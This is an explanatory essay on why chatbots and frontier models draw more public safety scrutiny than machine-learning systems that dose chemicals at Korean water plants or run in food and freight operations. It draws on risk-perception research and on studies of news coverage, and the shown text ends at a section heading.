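# Why safety scrutiny reaches high-profile AI uses before mundane infrastructure uses

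## Where AI works in water, food and freight, and how little of the coverage it gets

Much of the press coverage, research and new law on AI risk concerns chatbots, image generators and the large models behind them. Meanwhile, waterworks, food factories, freight companies and power utilities have added machine-learning software to their daily operations, mostly unnoticed outside their own industries. Observers disagree about why the conspicuous uses received scrutiny first and whether that order does any harm.

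*Critical infrastructure* means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as water, energy, food, transport and communications. *Operational technology* is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and conveyors, as distinct from office computers used for tasks like billing. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Scrutiny* is any organised examination of a risk, whether by journalists, researchers, lawmakers, inspectors or auditors. These groups may examine different things, so a water plant can be inspected regularly without ever appearing in a newspaper.

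### Setting a chemical dose at a water plant

The Hwaseong plant in South Korea, owned by the state-run Korea Water Resources Corporation (K-water), can treat 260,000 cubic metres of drinking water a day. The raw water contains clay, algae and microbes, many of them too fine to settle unaided. The plant therefore adds a coagulant, typically an aluminium or iron salt, which makes the particles clump and sink in a settling basin. Filters and chlorine then remove or kill most of what remains.

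The right amount of coagulant changes with rain, season and temperature. Traditionally a technician finds it with a jar test, adding different amounts to several jars of raw water, stirring them, and seeing which clears best. According to *Innovative approaches to greywater micropollutant removal*, the test is slow, expensive, prone to human error and very sensitive to changes in the raw water. In *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, a slide presentation of the company's system, Shin (2025) says an operator takes more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change in water quality.

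Software now makes that judgment at Hwaseong. As Shin describes the process, sensors measure the temperature, acidity, electrical conductivity and turbidity (cloudiness) of the incoming water and send the readings to the plant's supervisory control system, which operators use to monitor and control the equipment. A model sorts the water into one of ten types, including normal water, high turbidity, heavy rainfall and excessive algae. Regression models that K-water built from one to three years of operating data then predict the dose for that type, and the dosing equipment delivers it automatically. The analysis repeats with new readings every one to five minutes.

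K-water has built similar models for the plant's other stages. They set the inlet valve openings, mixer speeds, chlorine and ozone doses, filter schedule and timing of sludge removal. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) gave much the same description after its leaders visited. Separate software for the pumps forecasts demand, calculates the lowest pressure the reservoirs require, and picks the combination of pumps that will supply it. *AI Water Treatment Plant*, K-water's public account of the system, reports savings of more than 4% on chemicals and more than 5% on electricity.

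Officials from Tokyo's waterworks bureau toured the Hwaseong plant in October 2024 and recorded 25 employees still working there, in two shifts and in teams of four. Their notes, in Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025), describe human involvement in the AI-calculated chemical doses as "minimal". Before the software runs, engineers at such a plant can choose its training records and cap the dose it may order. Once it is running, an operator can switch dosing back to manual, or a laboratory sample can show that the meters are wrong. All of these safeguards except the cap depend on somebody noticing that a plausible number is wrong.

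Suppose a turbidity sensor fouls during a storm and reads low, or the river brings a kind of algal bloom absent from the training data, and the model sets the coagulant dose too low without anyone noticing. Fine particles then stay suspended through the settling basin, the filters clog or let some of them through, and cloudier water enters the mains. These particles can shield microbes from chlorine. *Some Hardware and Instrumentation Aspects of the Development of an Automation System* cites World Health Organization guidance that low turbidity indicates that treatment has removed pathogens, that water is visibly cloudy at 4 units and above, and that "crystal-clear" water lies below 1. A customer might drink water between those two values without seeing anything wrong.

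This chain of events at Hwaseong is hypothetical, and several barriers could stop it: a turbidity meter after the settling basin, the filters, and the final dose of chlorine. But these barriers are not fully independent. According to Shin, the coagulant, mixing and chlorine calculations all use temperature readings, so one faulty thermometer could disturb all three.

The savings are worth checking for the same reason. The greywater review describes an experiment in which J. Kim and colleagues trained a neural network on eight water-quality and process readings to find the dose that would keep settled water below 1 turbidity unit. They then examined how turbidity would change if the plant cut the predicted dose by 5, 10, 15 or 20%. If operators used to overdose out of caution, such a cut saves money with no downside. If they did not, it reduces the safety margin, and a plant can tell which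 case applies only by checking its turbidity readings.

### Advice, control and the arrival of language models

Some plant software only advises operators. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) presents a model that simulates how a wastewater plant would respond to a planned change in its settings. It runs in about 1.2 seconds on a single ordinary processor, so an operator can try several options before or during a shift. The developers describe it as a screening aid and leave every decision about the equipment to the operators, so an error affects the equipment only if an operator acts on it.

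However, companies do move from using AI for advice to giving it control. SK ecoplant, a Korean firm that runs water-treatment facilities and incinerators, announced that its AI would choose and apply settings without operator intervention, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*. Until then, the AI had only suggested settings to staff. The algorithm may barely change in such a move, but a mistake can run longer before somebody catches it.

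Most of the techniques used in these plants are older than ChatGPT. Shin lists random forests, gradient-boosted trees and nearest-neighbour methods, all of which learn a relation from past records and return a number or a category. They cannot hold a conversation or take on a new task. A language model generates text and can attempt almost any question. An agent is a language model that can use other software to take actions toward a goal. A dosing model errs by returning a bad number when conditions differ from those in its training records, whereas a language model can produce a fluent but false explanation.

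In October 2024, generative AI, which includes language models, was barely used in operational technology. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found no explicit example among the uses it reviewed. It attributed the slow uptake of AI in operational technology partly to fear of causing errors in critical systems.

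The separation has since become less clear. A year later K-water announced a collaboration with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on language models for the water sector and frameworks for autonomous plant operation, according to Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025). The software company MakinaRocks is now adding a language model to K-water's existing treatment system, on servers with no internet connection. The model will explain the system's recommendations to operators in plain language and look up information in the manuals. MakinaRocks' *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS ‘Runway’* (2026) describes no role for it in setting doses. Gigi Karmous-Edwards and five co-authors write in a September 2026 Water Online column, *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, that the sector is hearing both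 promises that generative AI will transform nearly everything and warnings about connecting autonomous agents to critical infrastructure. So even among water professionals, the debate has shifted towards the newest technology and away from the regression models that already set the doses.

News stories and policy papers also tend to conflate three kinds of incident. When a dosing model misjudges an algal bloom, the AI has failed. When an intruder uses a language model to find a way into a plant's controls, the attack is AI-assisted, but the plant itself may contain no AI. When a float switch sticks and leaves a pump running, ordinary automation has failed. Crichton and colleagues separate failures of AI inside infrastructure from malicious use of AI against it. The remedies for these two barely overlap, since securing a network does not fix a model trained on poor data.

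### Food and freight

A typical use of AI in food is a camera above a processing line. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity*, a report by the Science Council that advises Britain's Food Standards Agency, includes abattoirs among its case studies. Such software learns from labelled pictures of healthy and diseased carcasses, then flags signs of disease as new ones pass. Unlike an inspector, it does not tire and can check every carcass. It is more likely to miss rare conditions, because the training pictures contain few examples of them, and diseased meat may then continue towards the shops unless an inspector also looks. Another case study covers import document checks at ports, where language models could read certificates in many languages.

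Freight companies use prediction in the planning office, where it is less visible. A forecasting model estimates how many consignments each depot will receive. A routing program then assigns the loads to lorries and orders the stops, revising the plan as orders and traffic change. A dispatcher can usually overrule the program. Much of the routing is conventional optimisation that firms used long before the current interest in AI, so it is hard to say where ordinary automation ends and AI begins. A bad forecast mostly wastes money and time. For the public, it can mean empty shelves or, more seriously, late deliveries of medicine or water-treatment chemicals.

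### How far the systems have spread

The firmest numbers come from Korean water plants. Shin gave K-water's total as 43 plants in October 2025, and MakinaRocks put it at 44 in June 2026. Both have a commercial interest, since K-water is marketing its system abroad and MakinaRocks supplies K-water with software. Plants may also install a system without relying on it. MakinaRocks acknowledges that operators have struggled to understand why the AI makes its recommendations, "limiting trust and operational adoption". That is in tension with the Tokyo officials' note about minimal human involvement. Hwaseong was the pilot plant, and the others may well rely more on their staff.

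Korea's city utilities are further behind. Daejeon fully launched automatic AI coagulant dosing at one plant in May 2025 and expects it to cut coagulant use by about 5%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. Busan plans to start building its own AI plant in the second half of 2026 and finish in 2029.

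There is less evidence for the United States. In 2024, Crichton and colleagues found no current or near-term example in their sources of AI in the water sector's operational technology, and the federal documents on water were dated and lacked detail. They wrote that it was unknown how many of the thousands of organisations in the American financial, energy and water sectors used AI, or for what. These findings are two years old and may no longer describe current use. One sign of change is a Water Research Foundation project to test machine-learning control of wastewater disinfection at full scale, which Water Online describes in *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning*.

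The FSA Science Council reports that AI adoption in British food is accelerating, particularly in manufacturing, logistics and primary production. It judges that adoption is still at an early stage, because most of the applications it studied had not gone beyond pilots or controlled trials. The mention of logistics suggests that AI use in freight is growing, but not how fast. None of these figures, including the Korean ones, shows what share of a whole sector uses AI, so they don't support claims that infrastructure AI is already everywhere or that it hardly exists.

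### What the newspapers reported

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) measured which harms of AI appear in English-language news from 27 countries. They searched GDELT, a database that indexes online news worldwide, for articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that matched any of 41 terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "self-driving car", and found about 1.2 million. They kept those from national news outlets whose political leaning an independent site had rated, and were able to retrieve the text of 42,853. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then picked out the articles that described effects of AI and summarised each negative effect in a sentence. This produced 16,312 articles reporting 47,731 negative impacts, or nearly three per article.

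Two researchers on the team sorted a random sample of 1,060 impacts into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the full set. The model did badly on some categories, so the team limited the main results to six in which it had identified at least 70% of the cases the human coders had found. Societal risks, chiefly economic harm and deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles. Legal and rights-related risks, such as breaches of privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%, and existential risks, meaning human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, appeared in 7.24%.

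A failed dosing model would fit best under "system and operational risks", which covers malfunctions, dangers to life, unsafe autonomous operation, security weaknesses and outages. GPT-4o detected only 49% of those cases, so the main results exclude the category, though the hand-coded sample in the appendix includes it.

| Kind of risk | Share of 16,312 articles (GPT-4o's labels) | Share of 1,060 impacts (coded by hand) |
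|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | 28.2% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| System and operational | left out | 12.2% |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Existential | 7.24% | 3.6% |
| Content safety | 8.29% | 3.5% |
| Environmental | 1.86% | 1.7% |

An article can report several impacts, so the two columns measure different things, and the 12.2% for operational failures and misuse should be compared with the 3.6% for existential risk, not with the 7.24%. The press wrote about operational failures and misuse more than three times as often as about extinction. This fits poorly with a popular version of the complaint, in which talk of doomsday crowds out mundane failures. If any topics crowd them out, they are jobs, deception, privacy and bias.

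But the category is broad. Of its 129 impacts, 57 concern operational misuse, which ranges from unsafe autonomous operation in transport or energy supply to a chatbot's poor legal advice and automated profiling of citizens. Another 29 concern security weaknesses, 20 poor performance, 17 danger to life, and 6 interruptions to AI services. Allaham and colleagues did not count infrastructure separately. Even if every reported failure of AI in water, food, freight and power fell into this category, those failures would make up at most about an eighth of the sample, and the real share is probably far smaller. Water also appears under environmental risks, but that is the water used in AI computing and chip-making.

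The study's design also tilts its sample somewhat towards famous products. The search terms include ChatGPT, GPT and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but none specific to water, food or freight. An article about a "smart" treatment plant would enter the sample only if it also used a general term such as "machine learning". The search covers only national news outlets, which excludes the trade publications where much of the writing about AI in waterworks appears. Because the final sample holds only articles about negative impacts, a dosing system that works as intended adds nothing to it, however many people it serves. The low share could reflect journalists' neglect, a scarcity of failures, or failures that nobody outside the plant heard about. It is hard to tell which from public databases of AI incidents, since they draw largely on the same news.

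*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second paper by the same team, classifies 12,385 articles from six countries under a different scheme, which includes the category "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The share of articles that touched on this category ranged from 14% in Australia to 21% in Israel. GPT-4o matched the human coders almost perfectly on it, so these figures are more reliable than their counterpart in the 27-country study, but they measure something different. The category puts unreliable software together with AI that pursues its own goals, AI with dangerous capabilities, and even the welfare of AI systems. The paper's quoted examples from it concern ChatGPT's guardrails and the end of humankind. The team took its search terms from *New York Times* articles about AI and from news reports in the AI Incident Database,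 a public collection of reported harms, so subjects that journalists had already overlooked were less likely to supply a term. Like the larger study, the paper covers news only up to October 2024, before the AI agents and water-sector language models of 2025 and 2026.

Neither study counts coverage by where the AI works, so the evidence that infrastructure gets little coverage is indirect, but it is consistent enough to need explaining. There are three competing accounts. The first is that people pay attention to AI they can see and talk to rather than AI that could hurt them, which leaves infrastructure dangerously neglected. The second is that inspectors and industry safety rules already cover AI in a waterworks or a food factory, so a lack of headlines doesn't mean a lack of supervision. The third is that the imbalance is real but justified, because frontier models could do harm on a scale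 that no dosing system can and so deserve to come first.

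## The view that attention follows visibility rather than harm

Long before waterworks used AI, psychologists and sociologists studied why public alarm often doesn't match the number of people a hazard kills. They worked mostly on nuclear power, chemicals and food scares. Their findings support the view that the press and the public react to AI they can see, name and argue about, and that they overlook a waterworks' dosing controller for reasons unrelated to its safety.

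### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, both put nuclear power first. Experts in risk assessment put it twentieth, behind swimming and bicycles. The experts ranked ordinary electric power ninth, while the League members ranked it eighteenth and the students nineteenth. Unlike the other two groups' rankings, the experts' ranking roughly followed annual deaths.

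The researchers then asked people to rate hazards on other qualities, such as whether the risk is voluntary, whether the harm is immediate or delayed, and whether one accident could kill many people. Many of these ratings rise and fall together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds such clusters, to reduce more than 50,000 ratings to a few dimensions. "Perception of Risk", Slovic's 1987 article in *Science*, describes the two main ones. *Dread* combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. *Unfamiliarity*, which Slovic called "unknown risk", combines novelty, invisibility, delayed harm and poor scientific understanding. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

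These qualities also affect how people interpret an accident. Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) compare a train wreck with a small mishap at a nuclear reactor in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. The wreck may kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because everyone understands how trains crash. The reactor mishap may hurt nobody but still cause great concern, because people take it as evidence that the operators do not understand or control the technology and that worse will follow.

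Slovic's surveys predate chatbots, so placing one on these scales is guesswork, but a chatbot looks more like the reactor than the train. It is new, its developers cannot fully explain its answers, and some commentators link the technology to human extinction. A bizarre reply that does no harm may still make news because people see it as a hint of what a more powerful system might do.

A dosing controller might not score low on dread and unfamiliarity. Households cannot choose another water main or see the particles that shield microbes from chlorine, and one bad dose could reach thousands of them. Had Slovic's respondents rated "software that doses a city's drinking water with minimal human involvement", they might have placed it quite close to nuclear power. But most people think of tap water, which is old and familiar, and not of the software that doses it.

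The two factors therefore describe how people react to a hazard once it has a name, but they do not explain why some hazards never get one. The name could also determine how people interpret an accident. If a Korean newspaper reported a "turbidity incident" at a treatment plant, readers would probably treat it like the train wreck. They might treat the same incident like the reactor if the newspaper reported that an AI had misjudged the chemicals in the city's water.

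### How a warning gains or loses strength on the way

Kasperson's group wanted to explain what happens before the public forms an opinion. They borrowed the idea of a signal from communications theory and used it to mean any information about a risk, whether a person experiences the hazard directly or hears about it. Signals pass through "stations": the scientists who assess a risk, the agencies that manage it, news organisations, activist groups, opinion leaders, and networks of friends and colleagues. Each station strengthens some signals (*risk amplification*), weakens others (*risk attenuation*), adds or drops details, and sends on a new version.

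Kasperson and colleagues suggest that a station first filters information, since nobody can attend to all of it. It then decodes what remains, draws conclusions (often by rules of thumb), attaches values to them and discusses them with peers. Finally, it decides whether to tolerate the risk or do something about it, and acts accordingly. Four properties of the information can increase concern: its volume, open dispute among experts, dramatic presentation, and symbolic associations, such as the mushroom cloud that many people associate with nuclear energy.

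Some experimental evidence suggests that retelling changes a message. *The social amplification of risk framework*, a 2022 review by Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, cites work by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed risk information along chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate along the way.

Suppose a chatbot recommends mixing two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas. The user can see the mistake and post a copy within a minute. A reporter can ask the chatbot the same question and quote the answer. The company says the case is rare, outside experts disagree, and readers can compare it to films they know about hostile machines. The story has all four properties that Kasperson's group listed, and the person who first noticed the error also had the evidence.

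Suppose the dosing model at Hwaseong, the South Korean waterworks described earlier, orders too little coagulant for six hours. An operator sees the turbidity rise after the settling basin and attributes it to a storm or a dirty sensor, which may be correct. The operator switches to manual dosing and logs the change. If the finished water stays within its limits, the plant may have nothing to report to a regulator. If the water exceeds them, the report may well give a turbidity reading without mentioning what kind of software chose the dose, so a journalist who read it would not learn that AI was involved. This can happen even if nobody hides anything and everyone does their job properly.

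Filtering can begin even earlier, with the people who assess the risk. Kasperson's group describe the case of ethylene dibromide, a chemical that American farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. In 1984, amid strong public concern about contaminated food and groundwater, the Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol also released a significant amount of the chemical into the air. Politicians, journalists and the public therefore heard from the start about tainted food and water but not about the air. Similarly, if researchers build a list of AI risks from news stories, as one of the two news studies described earlier partly did, they will also leave out the risks that journalists omitted.

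Amplified concern has effects of its own, which Kasperson and colleagues call secondary impacts and compare to ripples in a pond. They expected no deaths from the radioactivity released in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident nevertheless devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation and more public opposition to nuclear power. Some of the response may have added danger, because operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and those are the riskiest phases of operation. Secondary impacts can also reach companies that had no part in the original problem. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, French rivals celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more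 than 25%.

The effects of a chatbot scandal could spread in the same way to AI in waterworks, for instance through a law that covers both or through customers who object to any use of AI in their water supply. Attenuation has the opposite effect, because people do not demand protection against risks they have not heard of.

Once the public learns of a hazard, calm official statements may not help. In one example from Kasperson's group of an event that could alarm people, regulators announce that a contaminant in the water supply poses only a very low risk compared with other risks, and the public concludes that the regulators do not care who gets hurt. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, also says that distrust of institutions and their managers plays an important part in amplification. A water company that had never mentioned its dosing model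 would have to explain it for the first time during a scare.

### Hidden hazards

Kasperson's group gave four examples of attenuation in 1988: indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins in peanut butter. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground and collects in houses, and aflatoxins are cancer-causing poisons that moulds produce on crops. All four hazards harm people one at a time, in ordinary settings, with no single dramatic event to report. They share this even though radon and aflatoxins are natural and invisible, while smokers and unbelted drivers can see what they are doing.

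The group did not regard attenuation as a defect in itself. People face so many risks every day that they could not function if they worried about all of them. Attenuation becomes a problem when a serious hazard gets less response than it needs. In a study of the American opioid epidemic summarised in the 2022 review, Cantor and colleagues found that the public response stayed muted before 2011 despite growing warning signs. In the meantime, the problem grew into a national health emergency.

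In their 1991 essay "Hidden Hazards", Roger and Jeanne Kasperson asked why some hazards go almost unnoticed until they have done great damage, and distinguished several kinds. *Global and elusive* hazards build up slowly and spread across borders, so there is no strong signal in any one place. *Ideological* hazards stay hidden because they come with something a society values. *Marginal* hazards fall on poor or remote people whom the mainstream seldom hears from. *Amplification-driven* hazards do most of their damage through secondary effects that ordinary risk assessments leave out. *Value-threatening* hazards change institutions and ways of life faster than a society can respond.

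The ideological kind comes closest to fitting the dosing controller. K-water presents its system as a way to save chemicals and electricity, and few people object to efficiency. The marginal kind might apply to small or remote utilities with too few staff to check a model's decisions, though the Hwaseong plant is large and well funded. A slow drift in dosing could also have diffuse effects, such as a few extra stomach illnesses that no doctor connects with the waterworks.

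An AI use can be overlooked without being secret. Lyytimäki, Assmuth and Hildén (2011), in *Unrecognized, concealed, or forgotten*, distinguish information that only a few people can obtain from information that anyone could look up, and deliberate omission from accidental loss. Their example of deliberate withholding is tobacco companies that tried to influence what the public heard about the health effects of smoking. K-water, by contrast, publicises its dosing system, and Tokyo's city government put its officials' notes on the plant online. The public could read about the system but mostly does not. Lyytimäki and colleagues offer reasons that fit this case: the criteria for news favour dramatic, fast-emerging and tangible subjects, specialist language puts off outsiders, and people leave an issue alone when they believe it is someone else's responsibility.

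The dosing controller differs from Kasperson's four examples in an important way. Scientists had already documented the deaths from radon and smoking when the group called those risks attenuated, but no comparable record exists for AI in water treatment. Low public interest is puzzling when a risk is known to kill people, but it may be reasonable when a system has no known victims. Calling infrastructure AI a hidden hazard assumes that it is a significant hazard, which needs separate evidence.

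### Noticing the pipes

The American sociologist Susan Leigh Star approached the matter through everyday work rather than risk. In *Infrastructure and ethnographic practice*, Star (2002) recalls founding a society with several colleagues for people interested in boring things, where members presented research on unemployment forms and the measurement of urine in a hospital ward. Star argues that other work depends on these arrangements, and that researchers overlook them because they are dull. A person who turns on a tap relies on a vast system of plumbing and water regulation "without usually thinking much about it".

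Star and Karen Ruhleder listed the properties that make something infrastructure. It is embedded in other structures, users do not have to reassemble it for each task, newcomers learn it as they join a community, and it is built on older systems. It also "becomes visible upon breakdown". For example, people think about the power grid during a blackout and about a bridge after a flood has washed it out.

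Chatbot users read the output, so they inspect it every time. Over a day, a chatbot may make thousands of small errors in front of the people who asked the questions. People at home don't inspect the coagulant dose used to treat their water, so only a handful of operators can see when the dosing model is wrong.

Star's rule should be applied carefully to waterworks, because a breakdown there becomes visible only when the service suffers. If the dosing model crashes, the staff switch to manual control and the taps keep running. If the model doses badly, the turbidity may rise but stay below about 4 units, the level at which people can see it. Customers may not notice either failure. The failures most likely to draw attention are those that stop the flow, discolour the water or make many people ill at once, and these may not be the most common.

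Invisibility also depends on who is looking. Star stresses that for a highway engineer, the tarmac is the subject of the job rather than background. Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, had already argued that something becomes infrastructure only in relation to what particular people do with it. Hwaseong's dosing model is obvious to its operators, the engineers who built it, and the American and Japanese water officials who came to see it. So the account explains neglect by the general public and the general press much better than neglect by inspectors, whose job is to look at waterworks.

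Star also studied classification schemes, and found that dull lists affect what people can count. Officials using the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases could record a fall from a car or a commode but not from an elephant. The classification had codes for addiction to heroin and absinthe but none for sniffing petrol, a serious problem among urban Aboriginal youth in Australia. The 27-country study of AI news similarly had no category for infrastructure.

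Chatbots are conspicuous now, but the same reasoning suggests that people could stop noticing language models if they become a routine part of other software, as one soon may for the operators of K-water's plants. Public scrutiny would then fall even as people came to depend on the models more.

### Limited room on the agenda

Even a hazard that people notice competes with other problems for their attention. In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs, writing about environmental politics, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, specialists may worry about a problem, but the public does not. Then an event alarms people, and they become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Next, they gradually realise how much a solution would require. Interest then declines as they grow discouraged, bored or uncomfortable. Finally, there is a long period in which the problem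 gets only occasional bursts of attention, though agencies and programmes created at the height of concern often remain.

Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that most people do not suffer from directly, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting enough to hold an audience for long. He also observed that conditions are often worse before the public discovers a problem than afterwards. On this account, infrastructure AI would be at the first stage, where almost nobody but specialists discusses the problem. A focusing event, meaning a sudden visible harm that pushes a problem onto the political agenda, could move it to the second.

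*Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes research by Frewer, Miles and Marsh, who found that people saw more risk and less benefit in genetically modified foods when media reporting increased. The fear appeared to subside as the reporting fell off, but the lower opinion of the benefits lasted for at least a year after the first reports. Bad publicity can evidently affect opinions of a product, as well as laws, after the coverage fades.

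Generative AI has fit the cycle less well so far. In South Korea, the number of news articles about it rose steadily from January 2023 to June 2024, with sudden spikes and no sign of the decline Downs described. Chatbots may be an exception because their developers keep releasing new versions for reporters to write about, and because hundreds of millions of people have used them.

In "The Rise and Fall of Social Problems" (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed that social problems compete for attention in many public arenas at once, including newspapers, legislatures, courts, foundations and research communities. They criticised the idea that problems rise and fall in a fixed sequence. Each public arena has a limited carrying capacity. Newspapers have limited pages and reporters, committees have limited hearing days, and citizens have limited concern to spare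 after dealing with work and family. Dramatic and novel problems compete better, although audiences can tire of a drama they have seen too often.

In their model, advocates first compete to define what a problem is about, and the problem then competes with unrelated ones for space. An editor who decides to run a piece on AI risk has already chosen AI over housing or crime. Within that slot, the chatbot has an advantage over the dosing controller because readers have used a chatbot, while a photograph of the controller would show only a room full of pipes. Kasperson and colleagues similarly argue that repeated news stories direct the public towards certain risks and away from competing ones.

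Attention in one arena also increases attention in the others. A front-page story gives a legislator a reason to call a hearing, the hearing produces another story, and a foundation that follows both funds research on the subject. This feedback could turn a small initial difference in visibility into a large one, even if nobody decides that waterworks are unimportant. In the model, attention to one AI risk reduces attention to another, but specialist arenas may have their own capacity. For example, a national newspaper's page on chatbots does not reduce the space a water-industry magazine has for chlorine dosing.

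### What Korean readers and reporters said about generative AI

Few researchers have applied these ideas to AI using large datasets. Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, used Kasperson's framework to compare news coverage of generative AI with readers' reactions in South Korea. They searched Naver, the country's largest news portal, for articles from January 2023 to June 2024 that contained the Korean phrase for "generative AI", and collected all 56,468 they found, from 115 outlets. They also collected up to ten comments per article, choosing those with the most likes minus dislikes, for a total of 68,393.

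The researchers split the articles into about 1.78 million sentences and dropped comments of three words or fewer. A language model then grouped texts with similar meanings into topics. The six largest news topics were business adoption, robots and services, new business models, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, company profits, and stock investment. Together they covered only about 12% of the sentences, so the news was more varied than this list suggests, but danger did not dominate it. The largest topic among the comments was short selling, or betting that a share's price will fall. Others included smartphones, the regulation of games, and losses from cryptocurrencies.

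Kim and Jung then measured how closely the topics matched 22 known risks of generative AI. They turned the text of each topic and the definition of each risk into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between them:

similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A score of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. Kim and Jung treated 0.5 as the lowest meaningful score.

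| Rank | News articles | Readers' comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
| 2 | Misuse (0.558) | Industry disruption (0.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
| 4 | Governance (0.510) | Labour market (0.483) |
| 5 | Hallucination (0.508) | Leakage (0.482) |

Kim and Jung concluded that the media amplified risk but had a limited effect on the public, because the topics that newspapers stressed did not always appear in the comments. South Korea's official guidelines differed from both in emphasis, giving most weight to leaks of sensitive information and to hallucination, meaning false or nonsensical output.

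These results offer mixed support for the view that visibility drives attention. Generative AI was visible in Korea, and the number of articles kept growing. But much of the interest from reporters and readers was commercial, because the technology moved share prices, and had little to do with dread or unfamiliarity. Some people did express fear (one commenter compared ChatGPT to the film *Terminator*), but fear alone would leave much of the coverage unexplained. Cantor and colleagues similarly found, in their work on opioids, that Kasperson's framework gave too little weight to economic incentives.

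The scores also measure how closely a text matches a topic, not how much alarm it expresses. An article advertising a new security product would match "cybersecurity" as well as one about a disastrous hack. Kim and Jung acknowledge that they had no fully objective measure of amplification, and that comments under a news story follow the subject the newspaper chose. Above all, they searched only for "generative AI". K-water was already using older kinds of models to dose water in Korea, but an article about them would have entered the sample only if it also mentioned generative AI. The study can therefore show how Koreans discussed generative AI, but not whether they neglected older, less conspicuous models.

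### Whether the public is getting it wrong

Kasperson's group did not think their framework could show that the public has its priorities wrong, although critics of AI coverage often use this research to argue that. They wrote in 1988 that no "true" risk exists for society to distort, because people's responses help determine how large the consequences are. Three Mile Island's costs were real even though they came mostly from the reaction to the accident. On this reading, comparing the newspaper coverage of dosing controllers with their actual danger is not enough to show that they are neglected.

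The group did not hold this position consistently, since their examples of attenuation depend on the fact that radon and smoking kill people. The anthropologist Steve Rayner later complained that the framework treats the experts' estimate as correct and everyone else's as a distortion. Others, including Busby and Duckett, have tried to repair the framework by studying how groups come to see one another's responses to a risk as mistaken. This helps to describe a controversy but not to settle it. Anyone who claims that infrastructure AI gets too little attention has to choose a measure, such as expected illnesses or the number of people exposed, and defend it.

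The framework is weaker at prediction. In 1988 the group left open whether a theory of amplification would ever predict public reactions. Zinn and Taylor-Gooby, in *Risk as an Interdisciplinary Research Area*, judge that the framework has "weak predictive ability", and add that, despite hopes, ratings like Slovic's also failed to forecast which risks people would accept. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues themselves call it "a conceptual framework and not a theory". It predicts poorly because it can explain opposite outcomes. If newspapers were full of stories about AI in waterworks, one could explain them by dread of poisoned water, involuntary exposure and distrust of water companies. That the framework can also explain the coverage that occurred is therefore little evidence for it.

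*Social amplification of risk: the media and public response* compared 128 hazard events and found that amplification was systematically related to the characteristics of the risks and events. This suggests that researchers could test the visibility account on AI. They would take incidents that caused similar harm, score each one for how easily an outsider could see it and recognise it as AI before looking at its coverage, and then check whether the more visible incidents got more coverage. If they did not, that would be evidence against the account.

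The public may also have good reasons for its priorities. Technical assessments usually define risk as probability multiplied by the size of the harm. By that measure, a hazard that kills one person every year is equal to one with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, because both cause one expected death a year. Most people do not regard the two as equal, and the calculation does not show that they should. They also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, and who benefits. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Critics pointed out that Starr had inferred people's preferences instead of asking them, and had confused the risks people put up with and the risks they find acceptable, so the exact figure deserves little trust. But the distinction between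 chosen and imposed risks is reasonable, and a count of deaths leaves it out.

These lay standards lead to different priorities for AI. Concern about catastrophe favours attention to frontier models, because a dosing controller can harm only the people its plant supplies. Concern about consent favours attention to the waterworks, because a household that gets its water from Hwaseong has no practical way to refuse the dosing model and may not know it exists. People who dislike chatbots can usually decline to use them, though they can't always avoid the effects of other people's use.

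## The case that the neglect is dangerous

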